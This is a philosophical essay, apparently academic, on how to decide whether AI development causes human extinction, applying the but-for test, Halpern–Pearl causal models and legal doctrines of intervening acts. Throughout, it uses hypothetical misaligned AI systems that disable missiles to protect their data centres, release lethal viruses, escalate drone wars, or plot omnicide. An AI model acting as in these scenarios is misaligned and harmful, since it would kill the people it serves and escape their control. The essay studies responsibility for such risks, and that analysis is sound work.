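The but-for test is too broad when it counts oxygen and the transistor as causes, but it can also be too strict. Suppose AI kills everyone in 2060, and a nuclear war would otherwise have killed everyone in 2900. Humanity would have ended within a few thousand years with or without AI, so by the but-for test, AI didn't cause it to end. The war didn't cause it either, because it never happened, so the test implies that the end of humanity had no cause.

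Over a few thousand years, a backup cause of this sort is a real possibility, but natural disasters add little to its probability. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, or less than 0.4 per cent over 3,000 years. The chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself.

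The risks from human inventions are more worrying and much harder to estimate. Some researchers call the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. If Ord's figure held for thirty centuries, the chance of extinction would be 64 per cent. Relying on a guess about one century for the next twenty-nine would be rash, but Cappelen and colleagues also think that nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophes over thousands of years. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a nuclear war unlikely to end humanity directly. The examples below stipulate wars that would do so, and these wars represent any backup cause that people might bring on themselves.

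### Preemption and overdetermination

*Preemption* occurs when one cause brings about an outcome before a backup can, though the backup would have been enough on its own. It comes in two forms.

In *early preemption*, an event in the chain leading to the outcome stops the backup cause before the outcome occurs. Suppose two states are about to fight a war that would kill everyone. To keep its data centres from being bombed, a misaligned AI system disables the missiles on both sides. It then releases a virus that kills everyone.

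In *late preemption*, the backup is still on its way when the outcome occurs, and only the outcome stops it. This time the missiles have already landed, and the resulting famine would kill the last survivors by 2063, but the AI system's virus kills them in 2060. The war of 2900 is another case of late preemption, because only human extinction prevents it.

In *overdetermination*, by contrast, two or more causes are each sufficient for the outcome and all of them operate, so none is a backup. For example, the virus and the fallout might reach the last survivors on the same day, each doing enough damage to kill them.

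Under the but-for test, AI is not a cause in any of these cases. Lewis's original theory, on which a chain of dependences is enough for causation, can deal with early preemption. By the time the virus was spreading, the missiles were useless, so extinction depended on the virus, and the virus depended on the AI system. But the theory fails in late preemption, because the famine would have killed the survivors if the virus hadn't spread, so extinction doesn't depend on the virus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory quite radically. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2000) sets out the new version, in which causation depends on whether changes to the cause would change whether, when and how the effect occurs.

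### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach, which they and others have revised several times. The simplest version is in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). It models the situation with variables and *structural equations*, which determine the value of each variable from the others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had had a different value, we set it to that value, ignore its usual equation, and work out the rest from the remaining equations.

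A model of AI and the backup war needs five variables, each equal to 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false.

- *A*: people develop a misaligned and extremely powerful AI system.
- *N*: two states are set to fight a nuclear war in 2900.
- *K*ₐ: the AI system kills everyone in 2060.
- *K*ₙ: the war kills everyone in 2900.
- *E*: humanity ends within the time frame.

Circumstances outside the model settle *A* and *N*. The equations for the others are

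*K*ₐ = *A*

*K*ₙ = 1 if *N* = 1 and *K*ₐ = 0; otherwise *K*ₙ = 0

*E* = 1 if *K*ₐ = 1 or *K*ₙ = 1; otherwise *E* = 0

The second equation means that the war can kill people only if the AI system hasn't already killed them.

By Halpern's definition, a candidate is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The candidate and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. We can freeze some of the other variables at the values they actually had, and find that changing the candidate would then have prevented the outcome. We are also allowed to freeze none.
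3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The third condition is needed because a candidate cause can combine several events. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together also count as a cause.

The second condition does most of the work. The table shows what happens when we apply it to AI and to the war.

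| Test | *A* | *N* | *K*ₐ | *K*ₙ | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove AI (the but-for test) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove AI, with *K*ₙ frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the war plans | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we remove AI and let the equations determine everything else, the war kills everyone, so AI development fails the but-for test. But the war didn't actually kill anyone, so we may freeze *K*ₙ at its actual value, 0. Removing AI then saves humanity, which makes AI development an actual cause of extinction. The war plans are not an actual cause, because AI kills everyone with or without them, and freezing other variables at their actual values doesn't change that.

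Halpern also proves that any single event that passes the but-for test counts as a cause, since it meets the second condition with nothing frozen. So Halpern's definition doesn't exclude the transistor. It fills a gap in the first condition of the working definition, but the other two conditions are still needed to exclude trivial causes.

The result depends on having *K*ₐ and *K*ₙ in the model. With only *A*, *N* and *E*, nothing in the model would distinguish the AI system that killed everyone from the war that didn't. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, hold that a model of preemption needs some variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. They compare this to evidence in court, where the side on which a bullet entered may show who fired the fatal shot. In our example, the equivalent evidence would be that the last bodies contained a virus and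 no fallout.

Halpern and Pearl offer a version of the model that only keeps track of time, in response to the suspicion that these extra variables build in the answer. Applied to extinction, humanity would be extinct at a given date if it was extinct before or if something lethal strikes it then, and nothing could strike people who are already dead. AI still comes out as the cause, although no equation specifies which threat was responsible.

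Freezing can produce very strange situations. In the third row of the table, two states fight a lethal war, nobody stops them, and nobody dies. Halpern defends freezing on the ground that what matters is what actually happened, but he also gives an example in which it causes trouble. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Flipping the switch doesn't seem to be a cause of its arrival. But if we freeze the fact that the train didn't take the left-hand track, then without the flip it never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause.

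An AI system might similarly order its virus from a laboratory in Leeds when one in Lyon would have done just as well. The choice of Leeds didn't cause human extinction, yet the equations for the two laboratories are almost the same as those for AI and the war. Halpern excludes the railway switch as a cause by adding a judgement about what is normal, since a train that fails to take the track its switch is set for is less normal than what actually happened. But a lethal war in which nobody dies is surely also less normal than what actually happened, so this remedy might also exclude AI, which should count as a cause.

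The difference seems to be that the war was a separate threat with its own origins, while Leeds and Lyon were two routes for the same threat. The equations don't represent this difference. Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose an analysis that avoids freezing. They start with a model that contains no information about whether the effect occurs, then check whether the effect follows once the cause is added. They claim that this analysis handles preemption, overdetermination and switches. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that philosophers should be looking for a single causal relation, because events can be connected in many ways.

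We can be more certain that AI destroyed humanity in this story than that any of these theories is correct, so a theory that denied it would need fixing. Halpern claims only that his definition is useful, and he thinks no one could show convincingly that a definition of causation was the right one.

### Does it matter that AI got there first?

A simpler reply is that AI passes the but-for test if we describe the outcome correctly, as extinction at a particular time. Extinction in 2060 is a different event from extinction in 2900. Without AI, the first would not have occurred, so AI caused it. It doesn't matter that something similar would have happened 840 years later, just as it doesn't matter in a murder trial that the victim would have died eventually.

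This depends on how different an event could have been and still be the same event. In *Event-causation*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses a man who waves his right hand at an auction. The same wave could have been a little faster or higher, and Bennett asks why it couldn't even have been a wave of the left hand. Extinction a day later would presumably be the same extinction. If it came 840 years later, was caused by missiles, and killed people who hadn't been born in 2060, it would be natural to call it a different one.

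However, if a change of date makes a different event, anything that delays an outcome causes it. Suppose doctors keep the last survivors of the virus alive from March until April. The extinction in April would not have occurred without them, but they didn't cause human extinction. Bennett gave a similar example, in which heavy rain in April prevents a forest from catching fire in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. He thought no theory should persuade us that the rain caused a forest fire. Halpern and Pearl agree that the rain didn't cause the fire, but their definition makes it a cause of the fire happening in June rather than May.

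An AI system that killed everyone in 2060 would be a cause of extinction, and not just of extinction in 2060 as opposed to 2900, when something else would have ended humanity anyway. Its role would differ from that of rain that delays a forest fire, because the rain only keeps the forest from burning earlier and lightning later sets it alight.

People also tend to count something that hastens an outcome as one of its causes, but not something that delays it. A plausible explanation is that hastening leaves less time to prevent the outcome. Without AI, the two states would have had another 840 years to settle their quarrel, so humanity could more easily have escaped extinction. The doctors, by contrast, gave people more time to find a cure.

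Something can cause an outcome without bringing it forward. In an example Halpern and Pearl use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. On Tuesday night, Joe is disappointed because he can't drink his favourite cocktail from the broken bottle. Suzy caused his disappointment, even though it would have come at exactly the same time, and in the same way, if she had never thrown.

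Premise two describes an outcome of the same kind, because it concerns whether humanity survives the next few thousand years. In the year 5000, an Earth emptied by AI would be just as empty as one emptied by war. Treating the two extinctions as different events explains why AI caused the deaths in 2060, but not why AI is the reason nobody is alive in 5000. Halpern's definition does explain this, because it tests how the outcome came about and not when.

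An AI system that kills everyone an hour before an asteroid would have done so is therefore still a cause of human extinction. The system shortened humanity's existence by only an hour, which affects how much was lost but not whether the system caused the extinction.

### When the backup is almost certain

The working definition also requires AI development to have raised the probability of the catastrophe by more than a negligible amount. A likely backup seems to threaten this condition. Let *p* be the chance that the AI system kills everyone before any backup can, and *b* the chance that something else ends humanity if AI doesn't. If we set aside any effect that AI has on the other risks, the overall rise in the probability of destruction is

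P(*D* | *A*) − P(*D* | not-*A*) = [*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*] − *b* = *p*(1 − *b*)

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity. If there is no other threat, AI raises the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points. If another threat has a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity, AI raises the probability by 5 points. If that chance is 99 per cent, the rise is a tenth of a point, and if it is 100 per cent, the rise is zero. Judged by how much it raises the probability, AI becomes less responsible as the rest of the world becomes more dangerous, even though it kills everyone in the same tenth of possible futures.

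The condition avoids this result because it requires a rise *along the paths* that run through AI's capabilities. To measure that rise, we freeze the backup as before and compare futures with and without AI in which no other threat ends humanity first. The rise is then *p*, or 10 points, however likely the backup is, and the late vaccine still fails.

This may look circular, since *p* is the chance that AI *kills* everyone, and killing is a kind of causing. Halpern and Pearl face the same complaint about using causal models to define causes. They reply that the equations contain general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and that we combine this knowledge with the definition to work out what caused a particular fire. Knowing that a certain virus would be lethal is also general knowledge, and it leaves open whether that virus or something else killed everyone.

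### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

The backup cause can also be another AI system. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no one player can stop, because a ban would need the agreement of the whole world and everyone has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. A developer could use this as an excuse:

1. If we don't build the system, a rival will build much the same one.
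2. So the catastrophe will happen whether or not we build it.
3. So if we build it, we won't be a cause of the catastrophe.

The first step is a prediction, and it may be too confident. The rival might take longer or build something safer, or might be hurrying only because the first developer is. But even if the prediction is right, the third step follows from the second only if we accept the but-for test. Suzy could make the same argument about the bottle she broke, since Billy's rock would have broken it anyway.

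The argument has more force when nobody comes first. Suppose that five laboratories each build a misaligned system, and that on the same day each system releases its own lethal virus. Any one of the viruses would have killed everyone, and everyone catches all five. Write *L*₁ to *L*₅ for the decisions of the five laboratories to build. Then

*E* = 1 if at least one of *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃, *L*₄ and *L*₅ is 1; otherwise *E* = 0

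If the first of the five laboratories hadn't built its AI system, the viruses from the other four would still have killed everyone. The same is true of each of the others, so none of the laboratories passes the but-for test. But the fact that at least one laboratory built a system does pass, because humanity would have survived if none had. If "it would have happened anyway" were a valid excuse, all five laboratories could use it, and AI would have destroyed humanity without any laboratory's AI being a cause.

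The earlier and later versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition treat this case differently. The 2005 version allows us to set other variables to values they didn't actually have, provided the candidate cause would still be enough to produce the outcome. If we suppose that the other four laboratories built nothing, extinction depends on the first laboratory, which makes it a cause. The same reasoning applies to each of the others.

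Halpern's 2015 version doesn't allow this, because we can only hold the other four laboratories' decisions fixed as they actually were, and all four built their systems. Changing one laboratory's decision still leaves four lethal viruses at large, so no laboratory is a cause by itself. Humanity survives if we change all five decisions, but not if we change only four. The five decisions together are therefore a cause, and each is *part of a cause*.

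| Candidate | But-for test | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory builds its system | Fails | A cause | Part of a cause |
| All five decisions taken together | Passes | Not a cause, because each one alone already is | A cause |
| "At least one builds it", as a variable of its own | Passes | A cause | A cause |

The last row needs some defence, because Halpern and Pearl don't allow "*A* or *B*" to be a cause. They argue that once we know all the facts, "*A* or *B* caused it" can only mean that *A* caused it or that *B* did, though they admit they have no strong intuition about such cases. We can avoid the problem by adding a variable for AI development, equal to 1 if any laboratory builds the system, and making extinction depend on that variable. This is also closer to premise two, which doesn't mention who builds the AI.

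Halpern sees merit in both versions. The earlier one calls each laboratory a cause, as most people would. The later one distinguishes five laboratories that were each enough from five that were all needed, because only in the second case is each a cause in its own right. He also notes that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause by his definition, and he proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones.

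The difference can disappear if the model is more detailed. Suppose we add a variable for each combination of laboratories, recording whether exactly those laboratories produced the catastrophe. The variable for the last four without the first is 0, because all five took part. If we hold it and the variables for the other unused combinations at 0 and then remove the first laboratory, extinction doesn't occur, so the first laboratory becomes a full cause. Halpern regards this as a virtue, since anyone who includes such variables evidently cares how the outcome came about. But whether a laboratory helped to destroy humanity shouldn't depend on how many variables someone includes in a model.

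It seems better to count parts of causes as causes. Sander Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, reaches a similar judgement about two assassins whose bullets pierce a man's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented his death, and Beckers considers each clearly responsible for it. He discusses a definition, which goes back to the legal scholar Richard Wright, on which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each bullet is a sufficient set by itself, and that set is empty without it, so each shot counts as a cause, as does each of the five systems.

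Counting parts of causes includes some odd cases. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote and the absence of poison together count as a cause of the drinker's survival, so the antidote is part of a cause. Similarly, an AI system might corrupt the controls for an asteroid interceptor that no country ever built. If an asteroid then killed everyone, the corrupted controls would be part of the cause, even though they didn't contribute to anyone's death. We can exclude such cases by requiring the part to have contributed to the outcome, as each of the five viruses did.

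### AI development as a whole and one developer

If nothing except AI threatened humanity, AI development as a whole would be a but-for cause in the five-laboratory case, and so a cause under every version of the definition. If a war would otherwise have ended humanity in 2900, AI development would still be a cause, for the reason given earlier. The number of laboratories does not affect premise two. Having many laboratories may even make its conclusion more likely, because the catastrophe no longer depends on any one laboratory's success.

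Each of the five laboratories is also causally responsible, though how to divide responsibility among them is a question for full causal attribution. But not everyone in the industry is responsible. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The first company's waste would have killed the fish by itself, while the second company's was neither sufficient nor needed. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause. By the same reasoning, a sixth laboratory whose weak system added a little to the damage but could never have killed everyone would not even be part of a cause. Halpern isn't sure that this is right, since the law would usually treat the second company as having contributed.

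In a real race, the laboratories probably wouldn't finish on the same day. If one system kills everyone in March and the other four would have been ready by September, this is late preemption again. The first laboratory is a cause of extinction, and the four unfinished systems are not, even if their builders were just as reckless. The rival laboratories may still have contributed by pressuring the first laboratory to skip its safety tests.

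The developer's argument does show that one laboratory's withdrawal might not save anyone. This gives the laboratory a reason to seek an agreement that binds all five, since humanity survives only if none of them builds the system. The argument doesn't give the laboratory any reason to think its own system would be harmless.

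## When the harm passes through human decisions

Suppose a company releases an AI system that can design viruses, and terrorists use it to kill everyone. One defense of the company is that the terrorists caused the extinction, because when someone freely chooses to do harm, whatever came earlier stops being a cause of it. This defense could hold even if the extinction wouldn't have happened without the AI system. Most ways AI might end humanity involve a human choice somewhere, so if the defense is right, AI will rarely be responsible for human extinction.

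### Free choices that break the chain

Lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act", and say that it breaks the chain of causation. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of it in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. Under their rule, an earlier event is no longer causally connected with a harm if someone's free, deliberate and informed act exploits the situation that the event created. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) explains that such an act breaks the chain even if it was natural and probable.

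The House of Lords relied on this rule in *Kennedy (no 2)*, where a man had supplied heroin to another man, who injected it and died. Lord Bingham reasoned that informed adults make their own decisions, so the supplier hadn't caused the other man to inject himself. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article about causation in the criminal courts, calls this a strange example of free action, because philosophers often use an addict reaching for his drug as an example of unfree action.

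The rule has exceptions. An encyclopedia entry that shares the book's title, *Causation in the Law*, discusses a government department that takes young offenders to the seaside, where they vandalise some yachts. If the department had hypnotised them, or tricked them into thinking the yachts were supposed to be vandalised, the law would treat them as its "innocent agents" and the department as having done the damage itself. Someone acting in concert with the first person doesn't break the chain either. Rescuers and doctors usually don't, even when they do their jobs badly. The entry suggests this is because we bear more of the risk of what other people do when we give them a *reason* to do it than when we merely give them an *opportunity*.

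Some court decisions are hard to reconcile with the rule even with these exceptions. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept. After six months in a coma he woke to constant pain, and when doctors ruled out any improvement he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal. His decision was careful, informed and uncoerced. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that a jury should decide whether the woman had murdered him, based on whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends the appeal judges by citing the philosopher Joel Feinberg's principle that the more predictable a person's behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal chain.

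It is also unclear what "breaking" a chain means. Suppose a man stabs someone, and the ambulance taking the victim to hospital falls into a river when a bridge collapses. The law will probably not hold the attacker responsible for the drowning. But as *Causation in the Law* points out, the stabbing contributed to the death, because it put the victim in the ambulance. Hart and Honoré thought that we explain an event by tracing its causes back until we reach something abnormal.

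They also thought that we compare complicated cases with the simplest kind, in which we say "He did it". They argued that this comparison fails when the harm needed someone else's intervention (quoted in Steward 2014, *Causing Things and Doing Things*). This may be why "the terrorists destroyed humanity" sounds more natural than "AI destroyed humanity" when both were causes.

The directors' excuse therefore concerns which cause to name, or whom to hold liable. Even if we would name another cause first, the working definition covers what people do because of AI's capabilities, provided that AI development noticeably raised the probability of catastrophe.

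Human choices do affect that probability. Let *q* be the chance that people make a harmful choice because of what the AI can do, and *s* the chance that a catastrophe follows if they do. With other threats held fixed, AI development raises the probability of catastrophe along this path by

*q* × *s*

If *q* is 20 per cent and *s* is 25 per cent, the rise is 5 percentage points, however free the choice was. If the choice is so bizarre that a well-informed observer would give it a one-in-a-billion chance, the rise is negligible. In this respect the definition is closer to Feinberg's principle than to Hart and Honoré's rule.

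The definition differs from the law in one case. Judges often say that intended consequences are never too remote, so an attacker who succeeds by a freak accident is still responsible. Suppose a misaligned AI system tries to kill everyone with a plan that has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and the plan works. Most people would say that the AI destroyed humanity, but the definition excludes the case if the system had no better plan. This is a counterexample to the definition, though a case this improbable adds almost nothing to the risk from AI.

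### Terrorists, generals and voters

The terrorists who use AI to make a virus are the clearest case of a free act under Hart and Honoré's rule, since they know what they are doing and exploit what the company built. Under the working definition, AI development is still responsible if the terrorists needed the system's help and somebody was reasonably likely to use it that way. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story of this kind. ("Omnicide" means the killing of all or almost all humans.) Several groups want to kill everyone, but their plans have many steps that could go wrong, so they rehearse with AI systems in simulated worlds until they have fixed the problems, and then they attack.

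The verdict changes if the terrorists had the same design in a textbook and asked the AI system only because it was quicker. They would then have carried out the plan anyway, and using AI was just one way to do it, like choosing between laboratories in Leeds and Lyon. Hart and Honoré were similarly reluctant to say that an accomplice who sells a killer a gun straightforwardly contributes to the death, and the doubt is strongest when the killer could easily have got a gun elsewhere.

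It is harder to classify a weak system that gives a powerful group the last small boost it needs. The catastrophe would not have happened without the boost, but how much developing the system raised the probability of catastrophe depends on how likely it was, at the time, that some group would be so close to succeeding. If there were dozens of such groups, even a slight improvement in their abilities could be dangerous.

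Generals who give AI control of their weapons usually don't intend to kill everyone. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, governments let AI systems command fleets of millions of drones and program them with "red lines" that trigger an automatic attack. One side crosses a line, the other side's response crosses a more serious one, and the fighting grows into a war that kills almost everyone. Human leaders would like to reverse the escalation, but doing so is difficult in practice and makes them look weak.

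The governments chose freely to hand over control, but they didn't know how the red lines would interact, and they weren't using AI to bring about human extinction. So the handover wouldn't break the causal chain even under Hart and Honoré's rule. The working definition includes the case because AI's ability to make the decisions quickly was the reason the governments delegated them. The governments are causes too, but that doesn't stop AI from being one. The law treats someone who sets a spring-gun, a trap that shoots whoever trips it, as having killed the victim directly, even though the gun also played a part.

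Voters who reject a ban on AI, by contrast, contribute by leaving something undone. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be causes. According to *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks they can't, since they are "no things at all". Hart and Honoré thought they could, as when driving in the dark without lights causes an accident. Summers explains that, on their view, such an omission is a cause because something that is normally there, and would have prevented the harm, is missing.

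AI remains a cause whether or not omissions can be causes. If they can't, the voters' failure to ban AI can't replace AI as the cause of the catastrophe. If they can, the failure is a further cause alongside AI. The failure also doesn't fit the description of an intervening act, because the voters weren't trying to exploit AI's dangers. They may not have been well informed either, since Cappelen and colleagues think one obstacle to a ban is the lack of agreement that AI is an existential threat. And if the vote took place before anyone built the system, it didn't come between AI development and the catastrophe.

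AI systems can also cause harm by omission. Suppose governments replace a working, human-run asteroid defence with a more accurate AI system. An asteroid approaches, the system decides not to launch the interceptor, and everyone dies. The asteroid killed them, but human operators would have stopped it, and governments replaced those operators because the AI was more accurate. If there was a real chance of this when developers built the system, AI development is non-trivially responsible. In the original asteroid case it wasn't, because nobody could have deflected the asteroid with or without AI.

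### A war over AI that nobody has built

Cappelen and colleagues set aside the possibility that the United States and China fight a nuclear war over AI before either has a powerful system. If that war killed everyone, one could argue that AI was responsible, since the war would not have happened without the AI race.

Imagine two prospectors who kill each other over a claim that turns out to contain no gold. Their competition for gold caused their deaths, and digging for gold played a part, because neither would have been there otherwise. Gold itself didn't cause the deaths, because there was none. Similarly, in the war over the AI race, competition over AI and the attempt to develop powerful AI both caused the deaths, but powerful AI itself didn't, because it never existed.

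The working definition excludes this war for two reasons. It covers only the effects of developing extremely powerful AI, and in this case nobody succeeded in developing it. The states also acted because of capabilities they *expected* a future system to have, not capabilities that an existing system had.

The difference also matters in the earlier example, where a war over a powerful AI system kills everyone while the system sits idle. Developing AI was a cause of that extinction, but the system's actual capabilities were not, because the war would have gone the same way if the finished system had turned out to be useless.

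| Case | Caused by AI systems? | Caused by developing AI? | Caused by competition over AI? | Meets the working definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists need an AI system to make their weapon | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Rival states give AI control of their weapons, and the systems escalate a conflict | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| States fight over a powerful system that nobody finishes | No | Only by the attempt | Yes | No |
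| States fight over a powerful system, which stays switched off | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A war over the AI race is harder to classify if weaker AI systems are already in use. A state might attack because a rival's existing AI can find that state's hidden missile submarines. The state would then be responding to something AI can already do. These weaker systems might also qualify as extremely powerful if they turned out to be enough to cause extinction. The classification depends on whether the states fought over what AI could already do or over what they expected it to do later.

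Someone deciding whether to sign a treaty to end the race to build AI should count all of these wars, because the treaty might prevent any of them. But the claim that AI would destroy humanity is narrower than the claim that competing to build AI would destroy it.

### The Crucial Scenario

Cappelen and colleagues call the earlier story the Crucial Scenario: a safety technology saves a city in 2030, and a stronger AI system destroys humanity in 2040. To see how extinction depends on the safety technology, let each of these variables be 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false.

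- *T*: the safety technology works in 2030.
- *C*: the AI system destroys the city.
- *B*: governments impose a lasting ban.
- *D*: a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040.

Suppose that governments would ban AI if it destroyed the city, but not otherwise, and that only a ban could prevent the later catastrophe. Then

*C* = 1 − *T*

*B* = *C*

*D* = 1 − *B* = *T*

If the technology works, humanity ends. If it fails, the city is lost and humanity survives.

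The dependence assumes, generously, that the ban would last a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues note that none of their examples of learning from accidents has held back a technology for that long. If the ban collapsed after a century and the stronger system then killed everyone, humanity would have died out within the thousand years even without the safety technology, which would only have made extinction happen sooner.

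The structure is called *double prevention*, because one thing prevents another that would have prevented the outcome. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) illustrates it with a bombing raid. A fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber goes on to destroy its target. The destruction depends on the fighter pilot's shot, but no physical process leads from the shot to the explosion. Hall concludes that we have two concepts of causation. The bomber *produces* the destruction, while the fighter pilot causes it only in the sense that it *depends* on his shot. In the same way, the AI system of 2040 produced human extinction, while extinction only depended on the safety technology.

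Requiring that causes produce their effects would exclude the safety technology, but it might also exclude an AI system that deliberately killed everyone, because a good deal of killing works by double prevention. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that even pulling a trigger can be an example, since in many guns it removes a catch holding back a spring. An AI system that starved people by shutting down the world's food supply would be another, since it would prevent something that would have kept them alive.

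Hart and Honoré's idea about omissions explains the difference better. People normally rely on food to survive, but not on the destruction of cities, so whoever takes away their food has removed a normal safeguard. But what counts as normal depends partly on custom, which is a reason to leave normality out of a definition of causal responsibility.

The working definition doesn't count the safety technology as responsible, because it assesses only the development of extremely powerful AI, which plainly is responsible for what happened in 2040. But the technology might count as responsible if we applied the same conditions to it. It was an actual cause of extinction, the causal path ran through the later system's capabilities, and it may have raised the probability of extinction considerably. Suppose that losing the city would have had a 30 per cent chance of leading to a lasting ban, and that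 without a ban the chance of extinction was 50 per cent. Saving the city then raised the probability of extinction by 15 percentage points.

The definition gives the right answer here, and excludes the transistor, because it is a test for AI development and not for everything that contributed. It would be a bad general theory of what it takes to destroy something. But if the figures were right, the technology would have made extinction more likely, and it would be a mistake to change the definition of a cause just to avoid an unwelcome fact about safety research. Cappelen and colleagues themselves warn that preventing one particular accident may barely change the chance of a ban.

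Human decisions also come between the technology and the catastrophe. In this scenario, a powerful AI system tried to destroy a city, and people kept developing stronger ones. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a near-accident could be enough to produce a ban. Governments could have responded to the attempted attack, and their failure to do so is another cause of human extinction.

### Chains that don't carry causation

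Tracing a catastrophe back to AI through a long series of human decisions, one step at a time, shows that AI caused it only if causation is *transitive*. This means that if one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. Lewis's original theory made causation transitive by counting any chain of dependences as causation.

In a well-known counterexample to the transitivity of causation, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards her and ducks, and it passes over her head. The boulder caused her to duck, and ducking caused her to survive, but the boulder didn't cause her to survive. Similarly, if an AI system launches an attack and engineers shut it down in time, the attack caused the shutdown and the shutdown saved humanity, but the attack didn't save humanity. Hall held that production, unlike dependence, is transitive.

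In the Crucial Scenario, extinction depends directly on whether the safety technology worked, so the scenario doesn't rely on transitivity. In other causal chains, the last event doesn't depend directly on the first. Suppose a president has decided to start a nuclear war. An AI system has accidentally disabled the telephones, so she gives the order by radio. AI caused her to use the radio, and the radio message started the war, but AI didn't cause the war.

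Halpern's definition gives the wrong result here, as it did with the railway switch. If we hold fixed the fact that the president didn't telephone, then without the AI she wouldn't have used the radio either, and there would have been no war, so the definition counts the AI as a cause. To avoid this result, we have to recognise that the telephone and the radio were two ways of carrying out the same decision. It would be different if she had ordered the war because the AI showed her a false report of an incoming attack. The order would still have been her decision, but the AI would have given her the reason for it.

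### Sorting catastrophes by who is responsible

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify AI's risks to society by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from safety engineering, where a *fault tree* divides the possible failures into branches so that none is left out. They hope this classification will show where new risks might appear and which policies could help.

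Their first type covers harms for which no single person or institution is mainly responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The other types depend on what an AI technology's creators intend and how well the technology serves those intentions. A system might have a bigger or worse effect than its creators expected, or they might not care about the harm it does. Criminals might turn it into a weapon, for example by loading explosives onto a delivery drone.

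Critch and Tsimerman ask who, if anyone, is "primarily responsible" for an omnicide, and answer by looking for an intention to kill. Their five categories are, in order, unintentional omnicide and intentional omnicide by states, by institutions, by individuals and by AI. A catastrophe that fits several categories goes into the first that applies.

This is a sensible way to organise prevention, since stopping a terrorist group takes different measures from stopping a war. But it doesn't measure how much AI contributed to the outcome, because the classification starts with omnicides that AI has already "driven" and so takes AI's causal role for granted. A nuclear war that generals fought without any AI would also be an intentional omnicide by states.

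Putting each catastrophe in one category also hides its other causes. In one story, a robotics company builds bioweapons during a conflict with governments. After a government attacks another robotics company, the first company releases its weapons, and most people die. This story is categorized under institutions because the company meant to kill. The government's attack and the robots that made the weapons without attracting attention also helped cause the release, but the category reflects neither cause.

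Cases that are causally alike can also differ in intention. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. They compare this to the legal doctrine of *transferred intent*, under which a murderer's intention to kill one person extends to others who die. The drone war therefore counts as intentional, although no government wanted it to end humanity. If a software error had made the drones attack and nobody had meant to kill anyone, the same escalation could have been unintentional.

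The last category, omnicide by AI, includes only cases in which AI systems intend to kill and human intentions don't already place the catastrophe in an earlier category. Counting only those cases as AI destroying humanity would exclude the drone war, even though AI systems commanded the drones.

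## When the outcome is loss of autonomy

Extinction is a fact about how many people are alive. After the drone war, a visitor from another planet could confirm that almost everyone was dead without knowing who or what had commanded the drones. But loss of autonomy, as Cappelen and colleagues define it, requires AI systems to be the dominant party, so the visitor couldn't confirm it without finding out that AI had done it.

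Sunburn works the same way. As the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out, a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. A doctor who tells you that the sun caused your burn is making a diagnosis, since a heat lamp could have left the same mark, but telling you that the sun caused your *sunburn* adds no information.

### A description that leaves AI out

An outcome that includes AI dominance meets the first two conditions of the working definition before anyone has looked at the world, which leaves only the rise in probability. Write *L* for loss of autonomy in Cappelen and colleagues' sense. It can't happen without powerful AI, so P(*L* | not-*A*) is zero and

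P(*L* | *A*) − P(*L* | not-*A*) = P(*L* | *A*)

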